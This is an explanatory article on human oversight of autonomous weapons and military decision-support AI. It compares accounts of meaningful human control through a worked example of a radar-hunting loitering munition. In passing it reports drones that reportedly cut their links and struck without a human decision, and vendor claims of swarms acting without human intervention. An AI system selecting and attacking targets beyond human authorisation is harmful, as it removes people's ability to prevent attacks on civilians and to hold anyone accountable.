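# Human oversight of autonomous weapons at the operational and strategic levels of war

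## What are the levels of war, and where is AI used at each?

Human oversight of autonomous weapons means the ways people direct, check and can stop weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Governments have discussed it since 2014 in expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Most agree that control requires more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but they have not settled what else it requires. They have mostly discussed individual weapons and the people who operate them. However, armed forces make many decisions about force in headquarters and government offices, well before anyone launches a weapon, and AI is now used in that work too.

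### From a political aim to a single strike

Military doctrine divides war into three levels. At the strategic level, political and senior military leaders decide whether to fight, for what aims and within what limits. At the operational level, a headquarters plans and runs a campaign, turning those aims into tasks for tactical forces. At the tactical level, units and weapons carry out individual attacks on the enemy. The vocabulary is Western, but most major militaries recognise three such levels of command, according to *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic prepared for the international debate on autonomous weapons.

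Suppose that a state is firing missiles from its coast at merchant ships in a strait. At the strategic level, another government decides to reopen the strait by force but rules out ground troops and strikes on oil terminals. Its senior commanders turn this political aim into a military objective, ending the missile attacks on shipping. At the operational level, a regional headquarters plans the campaign. It decides to target the coastal radars in the first week and the missile launchers after that, divides the coast into sectors, and sets rules on what its units may hit without asking. It assigns one unit to clear launchers from forty kilometres of shoreline. On the ninth night, the unit's drones find a launcher parked behind a fishing harbour. An officer then has to make the tactical decision of whether to strike it, with which weapon, and whether to wait until the quay is empty.

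The officer at the harbour makes only some of the decisions behind an attack. Other people have already settled that there is a war, that launchers matter more than barracks, which weapons the unit has and how much risk to fishermen its rules allow. The infographic shows this as an iceberg, with the launch of the weapon above the water and a long series of earlier decisions below it. The time available for those decisions varies. In deliberate targeting, staff study a target in advance and can analyse the information about it more rigorously. Dynamic targeting compresses largely the same steps because the target, such as the launcher at the harbour, turned up too late for the ordinary process.

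Decisions at the three levels may also differ in kind. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, reports an argument that tactical applications of AI generally make decisions by rule, whereas operational and strategic decisions often rest on values. Testers can score software on whether it correctly identifies a missile launcher, but they have no right answer to score it against when the question is whether an open strait is worth a war. The contrast is rough, since the officer who weighs the launcher against the fishermen also makes a value judgment.

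### The law at each level

Two separate bodies of law apply to such a campaign. The rules on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, govern the government's decision to fight. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The rules on conduct in war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, govern how the war is fought, and three of them come up constantly in debates about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack oblige those who plan or order an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means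 and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful. Waiting for the quay to empty is one such precaution. The two bodies of law apply independently, so a state fighting in lawful self-defence can still commit war crimes, and obeying the rules on conduct does not make a war of aggression lawful. The rules on resort to force apply to political and strategic decisions, while the rules on conduct apply at all three levels, as *The human element in decisions about the use of force* sets out. A headquarters drawing up a target list therefore has to respect distinction and proportionality, just as the officer at the harbour does.

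### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines one as a weapon that, "once activated", "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for the use of force, and engaging it means using that force. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning changed little. President Trump has since ordered another update, due by early September 2026 according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though no new text seems to have appeared by early December.

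Under this definition, a weapon's autonomy depends on who picks the target, not on how technically sophisticated the weapon is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s and that arguably qualifies as autonomous. A far more advanced missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a person is only semi-autonomous. The person's choice must also be fairly specific. Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target in the Pentagon's sense, but a weapon sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

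A decision-support system is software that gathers information or proposes targets, plans or assessments for a human to decide on. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees that developers built by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues explain how the systems are used through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that the American colonel John Boyd devised. The software sorts raw intelligence into a coherent picture in the first two stages and can generate and rank courses of action in the third, while people and weapons carry out the fourth.

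Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are defined differently, but they differ little in practice when a human merely confirms what the software proposes. For example, a program might scan drone video of the coast, mark an object as a launcher and recommend a strike, and an officer might then press a button that sends a drone to destroy the object. Under the US definitions, the officer selected the target and the drone was semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense allows semi-autonomous weapons to find possible targets and cue them to operators, provided that the operators keep control over the decision to select. But if the officer had ten seconds, saw only the image that the program supplied and had agreed to the previous fifty proposals, the strike probably hit the same place it would have hit without an officer. The difference between the two categories then depends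 on how much thought the officer gave to the decision, which an inspection of the equipment would not reveal.

Human confirmation is still useful because an officer who is able to refuse can catch a mistake that an autonomous weapon would carry through, and investigators can question the officer afterwards. But automation bias, the tendency to check too little and so accept a machine's output or miss what it did not flag, may make the officer less likely to refuse. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as software does more of the ranking and filtering, the human gradually goes from decision-maker to supervisor, keeping the formal authority to decide but choosing from options the software has already narrowed. They say the effects on people's thinking are measurable but give no measurements, so their essay describes how judgment could erode but does not show how far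 it has.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human role in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of finding, choosing and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without approval, but a person watches and can interrupt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or interrupt the system's actions once it is running. Just Security matches the human in the loop roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and the human on the loop to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A supervised weapon is still autonomous because it attacks if the supervisor does nothing. The loop terms belong more to the debate than to American policy. Before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies,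 a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The same machine can fall into more than one of these categories, depending on the procedure its operators follow. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission on its own. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

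Confirmed cases with the human out of the loop are harder to find. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without a human deciding to attack. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no such systems.

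All three terms describe a person's role in approving or interrupting a specific action. With one weapon, that action is obvious. In a headquarters, it might be a strike, a night's list of strikes or a plan for the next month. A commander who approves the plan may be out of the loop for every strike that follows from it.

### What oversight covers above the tactical level

Above the tactical level, "human oversight of autonomous weapons" can refer to three things. The most literal is oversight of a force of autonomous weapons that a headquarters runs over days or weeks. The closest current example is Task Force Scorpion Strike, a squadron of one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, set it up in late 2025. According to the command's press release in Seapower Magazine, *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever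 Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026), the squadron took part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, and in July it sent unmanned attack boats against Iranian port facilities. A multinational task force with air, surface and underwater drones is to follow.

Central Command did not say in its announcement whether any of these drones select their own targets, so they may not yet be autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's sense. That could change soon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has chosen the company Shield AI to install its Hivemind software in LUCAS, the drone that Scorpion Strike flies. Shield AI claimed that the drones would then "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", with a single operator commanding a swarm, but it had not yet demonstrated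 this capability.

The United States is also building a permanent institution for such forces. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to both buy drones and use them in operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon plans to have a nominee for the four-star commander by January 7, 2027, and an initial capability by October 1 of that year (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command needs legislation from Congress. If Congress doesn't pass any, the officials in charge wrote, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities.

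Oversight can also cover the software that a headquarters uses to find targets and make plans. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, made by the American data company Palantir. It combines satellite imagery, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and its models detect and track objects such as vehicles and buildings. Palantir says the software also alerts users when events match a rule they have set, and lets them ask about its recommendations in plain English. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny.

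The volume of strikes in a modern campaign explains the appeal of such tools. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran by April 9, 2026, including 1,000 on the first day, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, which attributes the pace to a system designed to cut the time for targeting decisions from days to seconds. The figures don't show how many of those targets software had proposed. Planning is changing as well. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer courses of action to commanders at every level. Just Security finds no clear place for such AI in the Pentagon's categories, which cover only weapons.

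Lastly, oversight can concern AI that informs a government's decisions on war or the use of nuclear weapons. Vestner lists possible uses: assessing threats, predicting how foreign states will react, simulating the course of a conflict, suggesting responses, and supporting the communications and intelligence networks behind nuclear command. In 2021, Vestner observed that states had not disclosed how they used or planned to use AI for military strategy, and public examples are still scarce. The closest is probably GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial language models. Annett and Giordano describe it as part of an effort to streamline routine tasks, which does not include advice on going to war. But if a staff officer used it to condense intelligence reports for a briefing to the president, AI would inform a strategic decision, possibly without the president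 ever knowing.

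## What does human control mean for a single autonomous weapon?

Most accounts of human control over a single weapon use the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on British policy, and that by May 2014 it was a major theme of the UN expert meetings. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) attributes its success partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which may help bridge the gap between states that disagree about autonomous weapons. The phrase also let diplomats stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

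Whether a weapon counts as under human control depends on which of the main accounts one applies. Suppose that in the coastal campaign an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, destroying itself. This one searches a strip of coast, twenty kilometres by five, for up to two hours. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored list of enemy radar types and attacks the first match. If it finds none, it ditches in the sea. The officer cannot recall it. According to that morning's intelligence, two truck-mounted radars were on an otherwise empty headland inside the strip. Fifty minutes after the launch, a crew parks one of the trucks beside a village clinic and switches its radar on.

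Some existing weapons leave more time for such surprises. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who worry about this kind of move towards a school or hospital.

### Control over each attack

Article 36 wanted the operator and the attack's planners to have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why any particular object was identified as a target. It also wanted a person to start the attack by a positive action, and the people involved to answer for the outcome. The officer with the radar hunter did take a positive action, but may not have had adequate information. The officer knew what kind of signal would attract the munition but not which truck it would hit, or where.

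*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, develops the idea from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not have control. Roff and Moyes therefore ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

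Roff and Moyes also argue that this control belongs at the tactical level. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that its drafters expected people to exercise judgment attack by attack. In their view, an autonomous weapon therefore must not go from one attack to the next without a human order, and orders from the operational or strategic level cannot replace a missing tactical decision. They fear that states could otherwise stretch the word "attack" to cover operations so broad that commanders could hardly predict the results.

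The radar hunter can strike only once, so its flight looks like a single attack. But Roff and Moyes also require a person to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and the report about the headland went out of date in fifty minutes. They accept intervention by a person, another system or a process, so an automatic cut-off might count. The two-hour cut-off came too late for the clinic, but a twenty-minute one would have ended the search in time. On this account, whether the weapon is under human control seems to depend on how long it flies compared with how often the enemy moves its radars.

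A drone that carried four missiles and destroyed four radars along the strip would be harder to judge. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several objects, but Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has settled how close together the objects must be or how long an attack may last.

### How much must the officer know?

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, base their standard on weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least thirty countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or planes while a human supervises but does not decide on each shot. They argue that a definition that ruled out such weapons would miss what is new about autonomy.

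They conclude that meaningful control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control. This standard excludes someone who presses a button every time a light comes on. It does not require an officer to know everything personally, since officers may rely on decisions for which other people are responsible.

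By this standard, the officer may well have controlled the radar hunter. The officer would have had control if tests had shown how the munition behaves, the officer understood its limits, and the intelligence gave good reason to think any matching radar would be away from civilians. The strike near the clinic would then be a mistake within a controlled attack. But if the officer knew that the crews moved their trucks every half hour, the officer did not make an informed decision about the launch's lawfulness, and the launch did not meet the standard.

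Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, asks for much more. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
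4. A program selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the human really deliberates, and rejects the rest. He ranks them this way because people under pressure fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. For example, they may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. This supports the worry about approval, but it doesn't show whether people do worse overall with the computer's help, because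 it covers only the cases where the computer was wrong.

The radar hunter is at level 5 on Sharkey's scale. Adding a video link and giving the officer ten seconds to veto the attack would raise it to level 4, and requiring the officer's approval would raise it to level 3, but Sharkey would reject both. To meet his standard, the munition would have to send back possible targets and wait while the officer considered them. It would then no longer be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

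Sharkey's conditions also include full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. ICRAC had asked for both in 2014, and Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody has had perfect, real-time awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown stone cannot be called back. Their objection is convincing against a rule for all weapons. It is weaker for loitering munitions, because an inability to abort matters more the longer the gap between a person's last influence over the weapon and its strike. A stone lands within seconds, while the radar hunter may strike two hours after the officer last had any influence over it.

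Current practice is also a problematic measure of human control. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that practice has itself shaped what states regard as enough control. Since the 1960s, air defence systems have automated more and more of the work, leaving operators to supervise passively and then decide within seconds. Bode argues that these difficulties contributed to failures that brought down civilian airliners and friendly aircraft, including the allied planes that the American Patriot system shot down in Iraq in 2003, a case Sharkey also cites. If Bode is right, a definition of human control that fits every accepted weapon may also allow some poor control.

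### What is the person there for?

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a professor of international law and a philosopher of science, use the reasons for wanting human control to work out what it must involve. They argue that under the laws of war, a human must be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Under criminal law, a human must be an "accountability attractor", whom a court can hold responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. To respect human dignity, a human must also be a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions over people's lives, including those of soldiers.

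Each role answers an argument for leaving the human out. Autonomous weapons might one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machines make different mistakes, such as taking a school bus for an ostrich, and that a person could catch some of the worst ones. On accountability, they discuss the philosopher Susanne Burri's argument that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise when killing is permissible, and that one who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the harm. They reply that a commander can't make that assessment reliably in a crowded, changing environment, and could plausibly plead ignorance afterwards. Burri's argument works well against an officer who knew that the radar trucks often visited villages, but less well against one who had every reason to expect them to stay on the headland.

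They also disagree about dignity. Burri thinks an attack by an algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion's attack on its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the comparison confuses checking that a target is legitimate with recognising the value of a life. The issue arises even for a weapon that targets equipment, because the radar truck has a crew. Nobody decided to kill those people in that place, since the officer decided only to destroy a radar somewhere on the coast.

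To turn the roles into rules, Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale, but the level of control they require depends on what the weapon does, where and how. By default, a human would choose the target, with or without a list from a program, but states could agree on exceptions. A human veto might be enough for systems that only shoot down incoming shells and missiles, and human approval might be enough for targets planned in advance or for places without civilians. *Filling the Empty Box*, their 2019 version of the proposal, had suggested the veto for all exclusively defensive weapons, while the later version limits it to defences against objects.

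Their rules would almost certainly exclude the radar hunter. They allow a weapon to act without approval or veto only if the time and space in which it operates are so tightly limited that its targeting decisions reliably trace back to a human, and they treat loitering as a reason for more control. They would not make an exception even for the British Brimstone missile, which cannot loiter, when it searches a box that an operator has drawn. The Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified so that people could select its targets, because its autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

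The Dutch government has taken a more permissive view, under which commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. On this view, careful planning might be enough for the radar hunter. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for targets whose location is known beforehand, but not for targets that appear during the mission. The Dutch view is closer to distributed control, in which many people each control part of a process.

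### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask when a machine's behaviour counts as someone's own responsible action. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and belongs to them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to help a person in the street and still be unable to go out, so their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the decision-making process and set two necessary conditions for controlling it.

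The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so it also covers what the system would do if the circumstances were different. Suppose the officer would not attack a radar with civilians close by. To track that reason, the munition would have to attack a radar that stood alone and hold back from one beside a clinic. It fails the condition because it registers only the radar's signal, which is the same in both places. It fails even on a day when the truck stays on the headland and the strike goes perfectly, because the good result was luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in snow.

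An alternative to a better sensor is to restrict the environment, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note. For example, an automated car that cannot deal with cyclists can get its own lane. If the radar hunter searched an area that no civilian could enter, its inability to detect civilians would not matter. A boundary in space and time can therefore make up for some of the sensor's limits, provided that the officer chooses it for that purpose.

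The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the munition's programmers know that it ignores its surroundings but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the officer accepts responsibility but wrongly believes that the munition avoids buildings. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

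This account takes a middle position on when humans must exercise control. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that NATO's targeting procedures are sufficient if commanders follow them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be remote in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. Commanders would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, resistance to tampering and ability to comply with the law in that particular place, and requiring them to understand these things does not ensure that they do.

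An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. An officer who launched the munition knowing about the clinic would have control and therefore be culpable. The account also does not specify whose reasons a weapon should track, which could be the officer's, the designers' or the legislators'. People who agree on everything the munition does can therefore still disagree about whether it is under control.

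### Appropriate human judgment

The United States instead requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let the people who command and operate them exercise appropriate human judgment. To support this, the Department of Defense's directive requires realistic testing, training and established procedures. When it released the 2023 revision, the department said that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. CNAS (2023) noted that the sentence on human judgment had not changed since the previous version and was central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for missing an opportunity to clarify the sentence.

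The standard resembles Horowitz and Scharre's in emphasizing testing and training, and in leaving room for the very different ways people already supervise weapons. But judgment does not guarantee control, since the officer may have judged the launch carefully and still had no power over the munition fifty minutes later. Whether that was an "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the circumstances and on who is assessing them. The 2012 version contained a firmer restriction. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, weapons could select targets without supervision only to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, unless senior officials made an exception. A radar-hunting munition with an explosive warhead would have needed that exception.

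### What the accounts assume

These accounts disagree about the radar hunter, but they share four assumptions about the situation in which someone uses it:

- There is an identifiable attack. Roff and Moyes make it the unit of control, and Sharkey's levels describe who starts or stops it. Tracking and tracing depend on it least, because they concern a system's behaviour in general.
- People know beforehand what type of target the weapon is looking for. The officer did not know which truck the munition would hit, but did know that it would be a radar of a listed type. Testers could therefore check how well it recognises one.
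- The attack has limits in time and place. Without them, the officer could not judge whether the intelligence would stay relevant or whether civilians were likely to be nearby.
- Some person is in a position to decide. That person has the authority to launch, approve or veto, and enough information and time to do so for reasons of their own. The tracing condition also allows the person who understands the weapon and answers for it to be a designer, but it still requires at least one such individual.

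## Do those tests work when a headquarters commands many autonomous weapons for weeks?

The officer with the radar hunter made one decision about one munition. Suppose the regional headquarters in the coastal campaign now wants to keep enemy radars off the air while its ships clear the strait. The commander signs a single order for launch crews to send 40 radar hunters of the same type into a 60-by-40-kilometre area each day for ten days. The crews choose when to launch, and the commander can cancel the order, but nobody has to make any other decision until the ten days are over.

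The munition works as before. It flies for up to two hours, and nobody can recall it. But the area is now 24 times as large, the period is 120 times as long, and there are 400 munitions instead of one. Most of the tactical conditions still hold in some form, but two basic ones do not.

| Condition | Under the ten-day order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People know what type of target the weapon seeks | All 400 munitions carry the same list of radars, so testers can check it once | Holds until the enemy changes its signals |
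| Someone understands the weapon and answers for its effects | The commander has time to learn how the munition behaves before signing | Can hold |
| A person starts the attack deliberately | The commander acts once, and the crews launch 400 times without choosing targets | Needs restating |
| The attack has limits in time and place | Each flight has a two-hour limit, but the order covers 2,400 square kilometres for ten days | Needs restating |
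| Someone can stop the weapon | Nobody can recall a munition in flight, but the commander can halt later launches | Needs restating |
| The decision rests on current information | By the last morning, the intelligence behind the order is nine days old | Fails unless someone renews it |
| There is one identifiable attack | The order could count as one attack, ten or 400 | Fails as it stands |

### One attack or four hundred?

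If each munition is a separate attack, nobody has judged any of the 400 attacks on its own circumstances, because the crews only follow a schedule. If the whole order is one attack, the commander did make a judgment, but this stretches the word "attack" in the way Roff and Moyes feared. It would also loosen the rule of proportionality, because the commander could weigh harm to a village on the third day against the advantage of an open strait, which would outweigh almost any harm.

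Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the law assumes each attack follows from a separate decision, whereas decisions to kill now arise from many connected sensors and platforms. The headquarters could restore some separate decisions by changing its own procedure. For example, it could divide the area into 24 boxes of ten by ten kilometres and have an officer open only those where fresh intelligence shows radars and no civilians each morning. Control would then depend on how finely the headquarters divides the order and how often someone reconsiders each part.

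Reconsidering the decision is important because the information behind it goes out of date. If the enemy moves each radar truck every twelve hours, each truck will have moved 18 times by the tenth morning. The commander knows this in advance, so instead of the trucks' current locations, the commander needs to know where they usually go and how often they park near people. But these patterns can also change. On the fourth day, fighting elsewhere might drive thousands of refugees into the area. The report about them could reach the headquarters within an hour and still go to staff who have nothing to do with the munitions.

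Scale also changes what the commander can foresee. Suppose tests put a munition's chance of hitting something it shouldn't at 1 percent. An officer who launches one can reasonably hope that won't happen, but a commander who launches 400 should expect about four such strikes, and the chance of avoiding them all is less than 2 percent if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because if the radar on a hospital ship resembles one on the list, every munition that comes near the ship may make the same mistake.

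The headquarters has one advantage over the officer, because at most 40 munitions are beyond recall at any moment, and none for more than two hours. On the first evening, the commander can still stop 360 of the 400. A sensible version of the recall condition would specify how many weapons may be out of reach at once, for how long, and how quickly a cancellation must reach the last launch crew. The commander can also learn from the first day's strikes, but these munitions send back no pictures, so someone would have to find out by other means what they hit.

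### Distributed control

Armed forces divided up the work of attacking targets long before they had autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Merel Ekelhof describes a routine night strike on a military compound by an F-16 carrying bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain.

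The pilot then goes through the cycle that air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess:

1. To find the compound, the pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach it.
2. Fixing normally means confirming what the target is, but the pilot can't see through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the headquarters that approved the target.
3. Tracking takes little effort because a compound does not move.
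4. In the target step, the pilot only has to load the coordinates. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted the compound, and because the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot often needs no further permission.
5. To engage, the pilot presses a switch when the computer suggests it.
6. The pilot may be able to assess only whether the bombs hit, so others may have to find out what they did.

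The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. A strict reader of Article 36's standard might conclude that nobody had meaningful control of this strike, even though a human flew the aircraft and released the bombs. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to look for control only in the pilot's role. Different people set objectives, approved the target, estimated the harm and chose the weapon, often before anyone considered which aircraft to send. Ekelhof calls this distributed control and says that "meaningful" control can still serve as a threshold for acceptable behaviour, as long as people apply it to the whole process.

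*The human element in decisions about the use of force*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), extends the idea up the chain of command by depicting the decisions that precede a launch as an iceberg. Specialist advisers may take part at every level, and Additional Protocol I obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders. The framework leaves out self-defence and direct contact between enemy forces, so it fits a planned campaign better than a sudden fight.

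This work describes the ten-day order well. Staff chose the area, lawyers reviewed it, and engineers settled the two-hour limit. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that operational planning gets less attention than weapon design or the final engagement, although planners make the critical decision of whether to use an autonomous weapon in a given environment. Sending the munitions over open sea or an uninhabited desert would protect civilians better than sending them over a city and letting an operator veto strikes. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that a commander's limits on area, target and time can matter more than last-minute intervention, and that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

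But the people who shared control over the F-16 had together decided to bomb that compound, while the people behind the ten-day order decided only on an area, a list of signals and a number of munitions. None of them decided to hit a truck beside a clinic, and their decisions taken together don't amount to a decision to do so. Under distributed control, people at a headquarters can decide on a target instead of the pilot, but it's also possible that nobody decides on it.

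### Control over planning and over design

A two-tier account of control tries to fill this gap by adding the weapon's designers. In the first tier, which comes from Ekelhof, military planning restricts what any weapon or soldier may do on a mission. In the second, engineers would treat Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions as design requirements. On this view, even a "fully" autonomous weapon is never free in the sense that worries people, because it acts within the commanders' plan and responds as its designers intended. More autonomy could even increase control if the weapon followed human reasons more closely than it would with a person steering it.

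The account is most useful when each tier makes up for a weakness in the other. The radar hunter can't detect civilians, so on its own it fails the tracking condition. But the headquarters and its munitions together might pass if staff reliably noticed civilians entering a box and closed the box in time. How quickly staff must act depends on the enemy. A daily review might be enough for refugees who arrive over several days and then stay, but it would miss a truck that parks beside a clinic for an hour. If planners can't work that fast, the designers have to provide a better sensor or a shorter flight.

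However, the account goes too far if it treats full autonomy as unproblematic merely because both tiers exist, since every weapon has designers and every campaign has a plan. The plan has to exclude the situations the design can't handle, and somebody has to check that it does.

### Command instead of control

Some writers would replace the word "control" with "meaningful human command" for weapons that people can't supervise continuously. Under this approach, orders, limits and delegated authority secure human responsibility. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, says supervision breaks down when many systems act in parallel, when they act faster than people can think, or when they act so slowly that people stop paying attention. The ten-day order involves many systems acting in parallel, and they may also act slowly enough for attention to lapse.

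Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, bases the remedy on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" for the period when nobody can intervene. The commander would work through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. They would then write down what the systems may and may not do.

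Devitt lists nine kinds of content for such a directive. It would describe the weapon, the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs, the types of mission it may carry out, and the legal framework. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the system must keep for later review. If the ten-day order had required such a directive, someone would have had to write down what happens when refugees arrive.

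The medical comparison has limits. A patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas most of the people at risk from the munitions never agreed to that risk. A doctor also interprets the patient's directive at the bedside and can recognise a situation that it didn't foresee, which the radar hunter can't do. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns, and doesn't endorse any particular use of them. The argument is only that if a state can justify using an autonomous weapon in some case, it should have to write the justification down beforehand.

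Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base their version on mission command in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter that shares Devitt's main title. Mission command means telling subordinates the aim and the limits and leaving the method to them. It goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. They argue that close control defeats the purpose of autonomy, since it gives up the machine's speed and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to jam. A machine given a mission could even split it up and delegate the parts to other machines.

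### Does shared control belong to anybody?

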